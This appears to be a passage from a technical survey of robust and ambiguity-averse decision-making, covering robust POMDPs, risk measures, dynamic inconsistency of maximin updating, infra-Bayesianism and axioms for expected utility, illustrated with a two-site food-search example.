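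Osogami proved that $V_t$ is a convex function of the belief if the uncertainty set is convex, and that the computation converges over an unlimited number of steps if rewards are discounted. Because $V_t$ is convex, a computer can still represent it as the highest of a collection of planes, as in an ordinary POMDP. The collection may be infinite, but any finite part of it gives a lower bound on the true guarantee. Osogami tested an approximate version on a standard problem called Heaven and Hell, in which an agent must choose between a good and a bad destination and can first make a detour to learn which is which. The information has a nominal error rate of 0.1, but the true rate may be higher by a constant factor. The program found a robust policy in 24 seconds.

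### When nature chooses, and what it sees

A guarantee also depends on when nature makes its choices and what it knows at the time. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) found in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* that earlier papers on robust POMDPs made different assumptions about this, often without stating them. Their paper recasts the robust POMDP as a game in which both the agent and nature may have incomplete information.

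Their example of a delivery drone shows why nature might either fix the model once or choose it again repeatedly. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown probability that stays the same throughout the flight. Wind also makes it drift, but with a probability that changes from moment to moment. In an intermediate case, a town may move its drone monitors around for a while before fixing their positions, so the chance of detection is constant only from then on.

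When the agent sees the state and nature chooses separately for each state and action, the best guarantee is the same whether nature fixes the model once or chooses again at every step, because the agent has a best policy that ignores the past. An agent that cannot see the state usually needs its memory, and nature can exploit that by changing the model between steps. Bovy and colleagues construct a robust POMDP in which the best guarantee is 66⅔ if the model is fixed and 65½ if it can change. The gap can be much larger for other kinds of uncertainty set. If nature could move the food before every trip in the repeated two-site problem, the guarantee would fall from 4.29 to 2.37.

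The order of moves can matter even more. In another of their examples, the agent's best guarantee is 150 if nature must set a probability before the agent acts, but 30 if nature can set it after seeing the action. In the second case, nature chooses 0.1 after one action and 0.9 after the other, and all the agent's policies do equally badly.

The worst case also depends on whether nature can see the hidden state. Suppose the two-site agent trusts a prior of one half, and its sensor has an unknown bias of up to 0.15 towards one side. If nature must choose the bias without knowing where the food is, a bias towards the left makes the sensor more accurate when the food is on the left and equally less accurate when it is on the right, so following the sensor still averages 0.75. If nature can see the food, it always biases the sensor towards the empty site, and the average falls to 0.6. An uncertainty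 set that is rectangular across hidden states, as Osogami's is, has the same effect, because it allows a different bias for each position of the food.

Bovy and colleagues sorted six earlier methods by these assumptions. Four, including Osogami's, let nature choose anew at each step after seeing the action, while the other two make nature fix the model before the agent moves. The paper behind one of the four describes a fixed but unknown model, then solves the problem as if the model could keep changing. Bovy and colleagues proved that, for any fixed number of steps, a policy with the highest guarantee exists and the order of the maximum and minimum can be swapped. They left open whether this also holds for discounted problems that never end.

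In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) replaced rewards with goals, such as reaching a target or staying out of danger forever. They assumed that nature chooses separately for each state and action, from sets with finitely many corners. They proved that these robust POMDPs and games between two partly informed players can be efficiently converted into each other, so results about one apply to the other.

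An algorithm can always determine whether the agent can reach a target with at least a given probability if both the agent and nature see the state, but no algorithm can do so correctly in every case if the agent does not see it. The same is true of ordinary POMDPs with no time limit, so the difficulty comes from the hidden state rather than from taking the worst case. Determining whether the agent can reach the target with probability 1 is easier. It takes linear time if both see the state and exponential time if only nature does. If both see only part of the state, it is still unknown whether any algorithm can do it.

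### A dial between the two objectives

When the uncertainty set has a single member, the objective is expected reward, and when it contains every possibility, the objective is the pure worst case. Enlarging the set moves the objective from the first toward the second.

The simplest version of the dial is ε-contamination. The agent trusts its prior $\mu$ with weight $1-\varepsilon$ and allows anything at all with the remaining weight $\varepsilon$. Its uncertainty set contains every prior of the form $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon q$, where $q$ can be any distribution over the environments. Nature does most harm by concentrating $q$ on the environment where the policy earns least, so the policy's value is

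$$\min_{q} \sum_{e} \big[(1-\varepsilon)\mu(e) + \varepsilon q(e)\big]V(\pi,e) \;=\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{e}\mu(e)V(\pi,e) \;+\; \varepsilon \min_{e} V(\pi,e).$$

This is a weighted average of the two objectives. As $\varepsilon$ rises from 0 to 1, the best policy's guarantee never falls and its average reward under $\mu$ never rises.

In the two-site example with the sensor on and a prior of 0.8, always going left has an average of 0.8 and a guarantee of 0, so its value is $0.8(1-\varepsilon)$. Following the sensor earns 0.75 in both states, so its value is 0.75 for every $\varepsilon$. The agent therefore always goes left when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0625, where the two values are equal, and switches to the maximin policy of following the sensor when $\varepsilon$ is higher. Lowering the agent's confidence in its prior, $1-\varepsilon$, from 94% to 93% is enough to make it act as it would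 with no prior at all.

The threshold depends on the problem. With the sensor off, the agent switches from going left to a coin toss worth 0.5 only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.375. With the sensor on and a prior of 0.99, the threshold is about 0.24. If the sensor is right with probability 0.9 when the food is on the left and 0.6 when it is on the right, an agent with a prior of 0.8 follows it from the start and adopts the maximin mixture only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.62. The same 10% of distrust can therefore completely change the agent's behavior in one problem and have no effect in another.

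It also matters whether the distrust applies once or at every step. A robust MDP with a rectangular set takes the worst case separately at each move, with weight $\varepsilon$ each time. With $\varepsilon = 0.0625$ and ten moves, the trusted model applies throughout with a weight of only $0.9375^{10}$, or about 0.52.

### Robustness as aversion to risk

The agent can also limit how far nature may distort the prior. Suppose nature can multiply the probability of any environment by at most $1/\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is then

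$$\min_{q} \sum_e q(e)V(\pi,e) \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le q(e) \le \frac{\mu(e)}{\alpha}, \qquad \sum_e q(e) = 1.$$

Nature gives the worst environment as much probability as the limit allows, then the next worst, and so on until the total reaches 1. These environments have a combined prior probability of $\alpha$, so the minimum is the average value over the worst share $\alpha$ of the prior. Financial risk managers call this average the conditional value at risk. It equals the average over the whole prior when $\alpha = 1$ and approaches the worst case as $\alpha$ approaches 0.

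If the agent always goes left under a prior of 0.8 on the left, nature can raise the probability of the right from 0.2 to $0.2/\alpha$, so the policy's value is $1 - 0.2/\alpha$. As $\alpha$ decreases, this value falls to 0.75 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and to 0 at $\alpha = 0.2$, where it stays. For any $\alpha$ below 0.8, the agent follows the sensor instead.

Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, extended this result to many steps. One agent plans for the worst case when any of its transition probabilities may be multiplied by up to $1/\alpha$ at each step. Another trusts the same probabilities but is risk-averse, so at each step it averages only over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of possible outcomes. Osogami proved that both agents have the same optimal actions in every state. The result extends to weighted averages of conditional values at risk with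 different levels of $\alpha$. ε-contamination is a limiting case, with weight $1-\varepsilon$ on the ordinary average and weight $\varepsilon$ on the worst case.

As noted earlier, a maximin agent of Wald's kind is not averse to gambles whose odds it knows. But Osogami's robust agent has an uncertainty set around every chance event, so it does not fully trust any odds. It allows for the possibility that nature might have made bad outcomes more likely, and so it acts just like a risk-averse agent that knows the odds.

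Applying the conditional value at risk at every step is also harsher than applying it once to the total reward. With $\alpha = 0.8$, nature can make a particular run of ten unlucky moves up to $1/0.8^{10}$ (about nine) times as likely. Osogami's *Iterated Risk Measures for Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Discounted Cost* shows that the repeated version has the advantage of keeping an agent's decisions consistent over time.

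Instead of setting a hard limit, the agent can assume that nature pays a price for departing from the prior. A common measure of the departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_e q(e)\ln\big(q(e)/\mu(e)\big)$, which is 0 when $q = \mu$ and grows as they differ. If nature pays $1/\theta$ for each unit of divergence, the value of a policy is

$$\min_{q}\Big\{\sum_e q(e)V(\pi,e) + \frac{1}{\theta}\sum_e q(e)\ln\frac{q(e)}{\mu(e)}\Big\}.$$

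Setting the derivative to zero, with the $q(e)$ required to add up to 1, gives $q(e) = \mu(e)e^{-\theta V(\pi,e)}/Z$, where $Z = \sum_e \mu(e)e^{-\theta V(\pi,e)}$. Nature tilts the prior exponentially towards environments where the policy does badly. Since $\ln\big(q(e)/\mu(e)\big) = -\theta V(\pi,e) - \ln Z$, substituting this into the penalty cancels the first sum and leaves

$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \sum_e \mu(e)\,e^{-\theta V(\pi,e)}.$$

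This is the exponential, or entropic, risk measure for rewards. For small $\theta$ it is roughly the average minus $\theta/2$ times the variance, and it approaches the average as $\theta$ approaches 0. For large $\theta$ the worst environment dominates the sum. If that environment has prior probability $\mu_0$ and value $V_0$, the measure is close to $V_0 - (\ln \mu_0)/\theta$, which approaches $V_0$ as $\theta$ grows. Environments with a prior of zero add nothing to the sum, so this limit is the worst case only among environments that the agent thinks possible.

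Osogami's 2012 paper proves the matching result for many steps. Maximising an exponential utility of the total reward gives the same actions as planning against a nature that incurs this kind of penalty at every step. Evaluating the total and working step by step are equivalent here because the exponential of a sum is a product.

The table compares the three dials in the two-site example, with the sensor on and a prior of 0.8.

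| Limit on nature | Expected-reward end | When the policy changes | Worst-case end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice with weight $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon = 0$ | Switches to the sensor at $\varepsilon = 0.0625$ | $\varepsilon = 1$ |
| Probabilities rise by at most $1/\alpha$ | $\alpha = 1$ | Switches to the sensor at $\alpha = 0.8$ | $\alpha$ near 0 |
| Price of $1/\theta$ per unit of divergence | $\theta$ near 0 | Begins to mix at $\theta \approx 0.29$ | $\theta$ very large |

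With a penalty on divergence, the agent's policy changes gradually. Once $\theta$ exceeds 0.29, the agent goes left regardless of the sensor with probability $0.29/\theta$ and otherwise follows the sensor. It ignores the sensor 29% of the time at $\theta = 1$ and about 3% at $\theta = 10$.

### Over-conservatism

Critics often complain that robust policies give up too much reward to guard against environments that will never arise. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses the example of a drone in an uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so planning only for the worst wind may be too cautious.

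Rectangular sets make the problem worse by adding combinations that could never occur, such as food on the wrong side both morning and evening. Statistical methods can make the agent even more cautious. In the interval method that Schnitzer and colleagues describe, an agent that wants 95% confidence in its whole model must divide the remaining 5% among all the transition probabilities. With ten states and two actions there are 200 of them, so each interval may have only a 0.025% chance of missing the true probability. The intervals therefore have to be wide, and the agent plans for the worst point in all of them at once.

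Even when the uncertainty set is reasonable, the maximin rule can fail to distinguish a good policy from a poor one. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with two states, only one of which brings a reward. From the unrewarding state, one action leads to the rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ is unknown and lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0 and the agent never leaves the unrewarding state, so every policy has a worst-case value of 0. The maximin rule therefore rates the two actions equally, although the second is better for every other value of $\xi$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\xi = 0.25$, always taking the second action earns 4.5, compared with 2.9 for the first.

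The paper addresses this by choosing, among the policies with the highest guarantee, one that no other policy dominates. A policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment in the set and better in at least one. The paper proves that such a policy, which it calls optimal robust best-effort, always exists when the set is rectangular. It also gives an algorithm for finding one, which needs little more computation than finding an ordinary robust policy.

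This rule doesn't lower the worst-case reward, but it only breaks ties. If two policies have the same guarantee and each does better than the other in some environment, neither dominates, and the agent needs something like a prior to choose between them. The rule also doesn't help when only one policy has the highest guarantee. With the sensor off, the two-site agent still tosses its coin and earns 0.5, even if the food is on the left 99 times out of 100. It could earn more in that case only by accepting a lower guarantee or using a smaller set of environments.

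Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the size of the set affects performance on two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a jointed arm. They first trained policies to maximise average reward in an undisturbed simulator, then added a planner. At each step, the planner shifts the predicted next state by up to a fixed distance in the direction that looks worst, and chooses actions that do well despite the shift. They compared the policies with and without the planner after altering the hopper's weight and friction and the arm's damping and gearing. The results cover five separately trained policies, each averaged over 20 runs.

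The robust version lost less performance than the original under every alteration. On the hopper with an altered weight, raising the permitted shift improved robustness at first. Results were stable at settings of 0.045, 0.06 and 0.075, but performance had declined by the time the setting reached 0.12, so too much caution hurt the robot even in the altered conditions that caution was meant to handle.

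Some of the benefit came from planning rather than pessimism. On the arm, planning without adverse shifts improved robustness considerably, but on the hopper, often only the shifts helped. The planner also had to stop looking ahead wherever its learned models of the robot gave conflicting predictions. Without this precaution, the robust version did worse than the original policy in a test on the arm.

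## How new observations change a maximin plan

When an observation arrives, an agent can either follow the policy it has already chosen or recalculate what is best. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the same action either way. A maximin agent that recalculates may abandon its plan, even if the plan already accounted for that observation.

### One prior and many

Take a problem with one observation and one move. Let $\pi(o)$ be the planned action after observation $o$, and $b_o$ the agent's belief at that point. The plan's expected reward is

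$$\sum_o \Pr(o)\Big[\sum_s b_o(s)\,R(s,\pi(o))\Big].$$

Each action appears in only one bracket, so the best plan makes every bracket as large as possible. An agent that recalculates after observing $o$ maximises the bracket for that $o$, so it chooses the action already in its plan. With more steps, the same argument applies at each one through the Bellman equation.

If the agent has a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of priors instead, the plan's guarantee is

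$$\min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_o \Pr\nolimits_q(o)\Big[\sum_s b^q_o(s)\,R(s,\pi(o))\Big].$$

The minimum over priors is outside the sum over observations, so the same prior applies to every observation. An agent that recalculates after observing $o$ minimizes only the term for $o$, and the worst prior for that term may not be the worst for the others.

Suppose the two-site agent knows only that the chance of food on the left is between 0.2 and 0.9. With the usual sensor, its maximin plan is still to follow the reading, which earns 0.75 on average whatever that chance is.

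Now the sensor reads "right". The obvious way to update a set of priors is to apply Bayes's rule to each of them. If the prior probability of left was 0.2, the food is now on the right with probability 0.92, but if the prior was 0.9, the probability of right is only 0.25. Going right therefore guarantees an average of only 0.25, while a coin toss between the sites guarantees 0.5, so the agent tosses the coin. After a reading of "left", the probability that the food is on the left ranges from 0.43 to 0.96. Going left then guarantees only 0.43, so the agent tosses the coin again. It averages 0.5, the same as it could get without the sensor and 0.25 less than if it had not recalculated.

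| Chance of food on the left | How often the sensor reads "left" | Correct when it reads "left" | How often it reads "right" | Correct when it reads "right" | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In each row, the unreliable reading is also the rarer one, and the other reading compensates for it. The original plan accounts for this, but the recalculating agent guards against a chance of 0.9 after "right" and a chance of 0.2 after "left", even though the chance cannot have both values.

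The problem arises only if the set of priors is wide enough. If every prior put the chance of left between 0.3 and 0.7, either reading would be more likely than not to be correct under all of them, and the agent would keep to its plan.

### Dilation and unwelcome information

An event dilates when every possible observation widens the range of its probabilities. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) repeats an example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the second lands heads with probability 1/2. After we see the first toss, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever way the first toss landed.

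In the two-site example, the probability that the sensor is correct dilates. It is exactly 0.75 before the reading, then ranges from 0.25 to 0.92 after "right", or from 0.43 to 0.96 after "left". The plan relies on this probability, so the agent loses confidence in the plan whatever the sensor reads. The probability that the food is on the left does not dilate, since its range narrows from 0.7 wide to 0.67 or 0.54, depending on the reading.

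Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation conflicts with Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good's result that free information is worth acquiring before a final decision. An expected-reward agent can always ignore what it learns, so an observation cannot lower the value of its best plan, but a maximin agent that recalculates its plan after an observation can do worse than if it had not looked.

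A new observation can lower what a maximin agent can guarantee, as in this example adapted from Grünwald and Halpern to the two sites. Suppose food is on the left with a known probability of 2/3, and the agent can look at a light that may be connected with the food in any way, or not at all. Before looking, the agent can guarantee a 2/3 chance of food by going left. After looking, whether the light is on or off, the probability that the food is on the left could be anything from 0 to 1, so the best it can guarantee is a 1/2 chance, by tossing a coin. An agent that foresaw this would give up as much as 1/6 in probability of food to avoid seeing the light.

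The updated ranges are correct. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days when she forecasts a 10% chance, and Grünwald and Halpern extend this idea to sets of probabilities. By their definition, updating every prior is calibrated in the two-site example. The range from 0.25 to 0.92 describes what the agent knows about the food when the sensor reads "right". The agent loses reward because it then applies maximin to that range alone.

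### When the bookie chooses

Grünwald and Halpern explain the change of plan by modelling the problem as a game between the agent and a bookie, who plays the part of nature. The agent's best strategy depends on when the bookie chooses a distribution. If the bookie must choose before the observation, the agent's best strategy is its original plan. If the bookie can choose afterwards, the agent's best strategy is to update every prior and recalculate, because the bookie can also use the observation and may benefit from it more than the agent does. On this view, the agent is inconsistent only if it plans for one game and then plays the other.

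The two-site agent should expect the bookie to choose the odds before the sensor gives its reading, since the food was already in place by then. Tossing a coin protects the agent against a different opponent, one who could change the odds in response to the reading.

No simple updating rule always gives the best strategy against an early bookie. Ignoring the observation is best in the light example, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring it is best whenever the observation might be unrelated to the hidden state, whatever the state's probabilities are. But sometimes the agent should neither ignore the observation nor update every prior on it.

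The Monty Hall problem is an example. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat. If both hide goats, the contestant does not know how the host chooses between them. Always switching to the other closed door wins two times in three, and it is still the maximin plan if switching has a small enough cost $\varepsilon$. A contestant who ignores which door the host opened will stay with door 1 to avoid the cost. One who updates every distribution on that observation will switch with probability $1/(2+\varepsilon)$, slightly less than half, and so will win only about half the time.

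### Keeping to the first plan

The simplest remedy is commitment, where the agent computes its policy once, stores it and follows it. This earns 0.75 in the two-site example. An agent that always goes where the sensor points would do this automatically, because it never recalculates. Commitment is harder when the policy must cover a huge number of histories, or when the agent observes something it never planned for.

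An agent can also keep to its plan by applying Bayes's rule to the least favourable prior alone, as Grünwald and Halpern note. In the two-site example, an even prior makes the right site 75% likely after a reading of "right", so the agent goes right as planned.

When the plan is random, the agent must remember more. In the earlier variant, where the sensor was correct with probability 0.9 on the left and 0.6 on the right, the least favourable prior makes the two sites equally likely after a reading of "left". The agent must still remember to go right with probability 3/13 after that reading.

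*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) develops a more general version, in which the agent applies Bayes's rule to a subset of its priors. In the two-site example, it could keep only those from 0.3 to 0.7. Whichever reading it gets, following that reading then guarantees 0.56, which beats the coin. The right subset depends on the available choices as well as the observation, so an agent that faced a different decision after the same reading might need to keep different priors. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) provides algorithms that are easy to implement, but these also require the available options or the original plan as input. The updated set therefore reflects what the agent intended to do as well as what the evidence supports.

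### Enlarging the set

Some economists prefer a set of priors that works for every decision. *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2002) considers agents that apply maximin at every stage and care only about what can still happen. It proves that such an agent is consistent over time if and only if it updates every prior by Bayes's rule and its set of priors is rectangular, meaning that any permitted probabilities for the next observation can be combined with any permitted beliefs after it. Maximin then separates into one problem for each observation, much as maximizing expected reward does.

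An agent whose set is not rectangular can enlarge it to the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the two-site example, the probability of a "right" reading can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.65. The enlarged set lets the agent combine the highest of these values with the worst beliefs after both readings, so following the sensor now guarantees only

$$0.65 \times 0.25 + 0.35 \times 0.43 = 0.31.$$

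Tossing a coin still guarantees 0.5 and is now the best plan from the start. The agent has become consistent but earns no more than the inconsistent agent did. It also guards against a sensor that is correct 31% of the time, even though it knows that its sensor is correct 75% of the time.

Epstein and Schneider give a similar example based on Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and a bettor learns first whether it is green and later its exact colour. Suppose she thinks there are between 15 and 45 blue balls. At first she prefers a bet on "blue or green", which wins with a known probability of 2/3, to a bet on "red or green", whose probability of winning could be as low as 1/2. If she then learns that the ball is not green, the probability of red is at least 2/5, but that of blue could be as low as 1/3,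 so she would rather have bet on "red or green".

Enlarging the set removes the conflict by reversing her first choice. The enlarged set contains distributions that give red a probability as high as 0.56, though she knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The guarantee of "blue or green" therefore falls to 0.44, below the 0.5 of "red or green". Epstein and Schneider accept that consistency is problematic in this case. The right enlargement also depends on the order in which information arrives. If the bettor first learned whether the ball is red, her original set would already be rectangular.

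In their defence of the method, Epstein and Schneider distinguish the set of distributions that an agent thinks possible from the set it uses to make decisions. The second set also reflects how the agent reasons backwards from its later choices, so it may include distributions that the agent does not think possible. *Dynamically consistent preferences under imprecise probabilistic information* similarly shows that a consistent agent may have to use priors that lie outside the information it was given.

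In other problems, a rectangular set describes the uncertainty well. Epstein and Schneider's example is a quantity that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance of going up always lies in a known interval but may vary within it from step to step. Every combination of chances within the interval is possible, because knowing the chance at one step doesn't narrow down the chance at the next, as it does for the two readings of a single sensor.

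### Counting rewards in branches not reached

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced another remedy, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. The theory comes from research on AI alignment and concerns agents whose world is too complex for them to model exactly. When an infra-Bayesian agent updates, it keeps track of the reward it would have received if it had observed something else.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give a version for problems with finitely many outcomes. Each member of the agent's set is a pair $(\lambda\mu, b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a weight and $b$ is a fixed amount of reward. If $f$ gives the reward for each history, the pair has the value $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$, and the agent maximises the lowest such value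 in the set. Let $L$ be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest. The update is then

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\big),$$

where $g$ is the reward in each history that the observation has ruled out. The agent afterwards rescales all the values together, which does not affect their order.

Suppose the two-site agent reads "right", having planned to go left after reading "left". For a chance $q$ of food on the left, the branch it did not reach contributes $0.75q$. Going right is then worth

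$$0.75(1-q) + 0.75q = 0.75$$

for every $q$. A coin toss is worth $0.375 + 0.5q$, which is only 0.475 when $q$ is 0.2. The agent therefore goes right. If $q$ is 0.9, going right now will probably fail, but the plan as a whole would still have done well, because the sensor would usually have read "left". The update preserves the value of the whole plan, so it preserves the ranking of plans too.

This works only if $g$ reflects what the agent would have earned. Wang (2003) describes an earlier result by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler that, in a related model of ambiguity, permissible updating rules must assume the unrealised event would have brought either the highest or the lowest possible payoff. Neither assumption works in the two-site example. After reading "right", an agent that assumed a reward of 1 in the other branch would go right with probability 0.75, and one that assumed 0 would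 do so with probability 0.25. An infra-Bayesian agent therefore has to remember its plan for observations it never made, so it needs some of the same memory as an agent that commits to a plan.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a choice between two arms, which gave a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The agent had to learn which arm was better. In risky worlds, the better arm also carried a small chance of a reward of −1000. The agent had no prior for whether its world was risky, so it took the worst case over that question and used ordinary probabilities for the rest. For agents that always chose the arm they valued most, the table gives the median shortfall from the expected reward of an agent with full knowledge.

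| Share of worlds that were risky | Infra-Bayesian agent | Bayesian agent with a correct prior | Bayesian agent that thought 1% of worlds were risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
| 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent whose prior was badly wrong, but no better than one with a correct prior, and considerably worse than that agent when most worlds were safe. A much less accurate prior would also have been enough to avoid the trap. The reported shortfalls imply that about 1% of pulls sprang the trap, and at that rate a Bayesian agent that knew which arm was better would avoid it if it thought more than 4% of worlds were risky. The program also handles only problems in which the state never changes, so the experiments provide little evidence about long plans, where consistent updating matters most.

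### Learning over many rounds

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves that an agent that always guards against the worst case can still learn from experience. The agent starts with a collection of models, each of which assigns a set of possible distributions to every action. In each round, the outcome is drawn from a distribution in the set that a true model assigns to the agent's action. That distribution can change from round to round and depend on everything that has happened so far.

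They measure the agent's regret over $T$ rounds against the true model's maximin value $v$:

$$\text{regret} = T\,v - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

with nature making this as large as it can. In a problem with repeated episodes, one round is a whole episode and the agent chooses a complete policy for it. The agent therefore commits within each episode and revises its policy only between episodes.

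For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows no faster than $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The best previous bound was $H^2\sqrt[3]{SAT^2}$. The new bound on the average shortfall per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples, while the old one halved only when the number grew eightfold. They also improve the regret bound for robust linear bandits, a family of one-step problems, making it proportional to the dimension of the model class instead of its square. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$.

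Comparing the agent with the best action in hindsight would not work in general, because in some robust problems regret measured that way must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The maximin value is a lower target, but it can still be demanding, because several models can be true at once and the bound applies to all of them. Suppose the food is always on the left and the sensor is off. "The food could be anywhere" is a true model with a maximin value of 0.5, and "the food is always on the left" is a true model with a value of 1. If the agent's collection includes both, its average reward must approach 1.

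### Whether consistency is required

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) treat these difficulties as a reason to reject ambiguity aversion altogether. They argue that if we accept Ellsberg's choices as rational, we must also accept aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs, which most economists would consider absurd.

Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad* replies that this behaviour results from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Epstein and Schneider's theorem shows one such trade-off. An agent may want to apply maximin to exactly the probabilities it thinks possible, to ignore branches it can no longer reach, and to keep to its plans. It cannot always do all three unless its set of probabilities is rectangular. Enlarging the set gives up the first aim, and infra-Bayesianism gives up the second. In Siniscalchi's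 view, an agent may reasonably give up the third, and an agent that foresees changing its mind has a good reason to turn down free information.

Walley avoids the conflict by weakening maximin. As Grünwald and Halpern explain, Walley ranks one option at least as high as another only if it does at least as well under every distribution in the set. After a reading of "right", going right beats the coin under some priors and loses to it under others, so neither ranks above the other. The agent has no reason to abandon its plan, but the rule alone gives it no reason to follow the plan either.

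The harm from inconsistency depends on the case. The bettor who changes her mind about Ellsberg's urn ends up with a bet on "red or green", which wins more often than her original choice only if there are fewer than 30 blue balls. She does not know how many there are, so the change may leave her better or worse off. But the two-site agent that recalculates does worse than its original plan under every prior it considers possible. For any chance of left between 0.2 and 0.9, it earns 0.5, while following the sensor would have earned 0.75.

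## Arguments for maximising expected reward

An agent with a single prior has no conflict between its plan and what it would choose after an observation, which counts in favour of maximising expected reward. Decision theorists have also offered more general arguments, most of which derive the rule of maximising expected reward from conditions that any reasonable preferences should meet.

### When the probabilities are known

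John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known argument of this kind in 1944. It concerns lotteries, meaning options whose prizes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* lists four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
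- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it likes B at least as much as A, it still does when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if we can give each prize a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Continuity lets us measure these utilities. Suppose someone choosing a holiday likes Amsterdam least and Cardiff most, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. Independence then lets us replace every prize in a larger lottery with its equivalent mixture of the best and worst prizes. This leaves a lottery between just those two, in which the chance of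 the best prize equals the original lottery's expected utility.

People have disputed both of the last two axioms. Many say they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10, but the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The economist Maurice Allais found a harder case for Independence. In one version, the prize depends on a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. When both options are changed to pay nothing on tickets 35 to 100, many of the same people prefer the one with the $2,500 prize. This switch violates Independence, because in each case the two options pay the same as each other on tickets 35 to 100. An agent that compared the worst prizes first, and the averages only to break ties, would make the same choices.

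Such an agent also violates Continuity, because even a tiny chance of A makes a lottery worse than B. But a maximin agent that follows Wald's rule averages over the probabilities it knows, so it satisfies all four axioms when it knows every probability. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the expected-reward objective to Wald's rule, since the two differ only when some probabilities are unknown.

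### Savage's axioms and the sure-thing principle

In 1954 Leonard Savage dealt with the case in which nobody supplies the probabilities. In his theory, an option is an act, which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. He defined probabilities through preferences. If an agent would rather stake a prize on the food being on the left than on the right, it considers the left more likely. Savage gave six axioms for preferences among acts and proved that an agent that satisfies them behaves as if it maximised expected utility under exactly one prior.

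The most important axiom here, P2, comes from the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, quote Savage's example of a businessman considering buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win, so he decides to buy without knowing which. Under P2, if two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the choice between them must not depend on those shared outcomes.

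The two-site agent that knew only that the chance of food on the left was between 0.2 and 0.9 breaks this axiom. We can see this by considering its choice after a reading of "right" and comparing the guarantees under two different plans for a reading of "left".

| Plan after "left" | Toss a coin after "right" | Go right after "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.425 |
| Go left | 0.475 | 0.75 |

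By P2, the agent should prefer the same column in both rows, since within each row the two policies differ only after "right". The maximin agent prefers the coin in the first row and going right in the second, because going right after "right" does badly if the left is very likely, which is when going left after "left" does well. Each move therefore makes up for the other's weakness. For an agent with one prior, nothing that happens after "left" can compensate for a loss after "right". Anyone who thinks this kind of protection is a good reason for a choice will reject P2, as people do in practice when they make Ellsberg's choices between bets on an urn.

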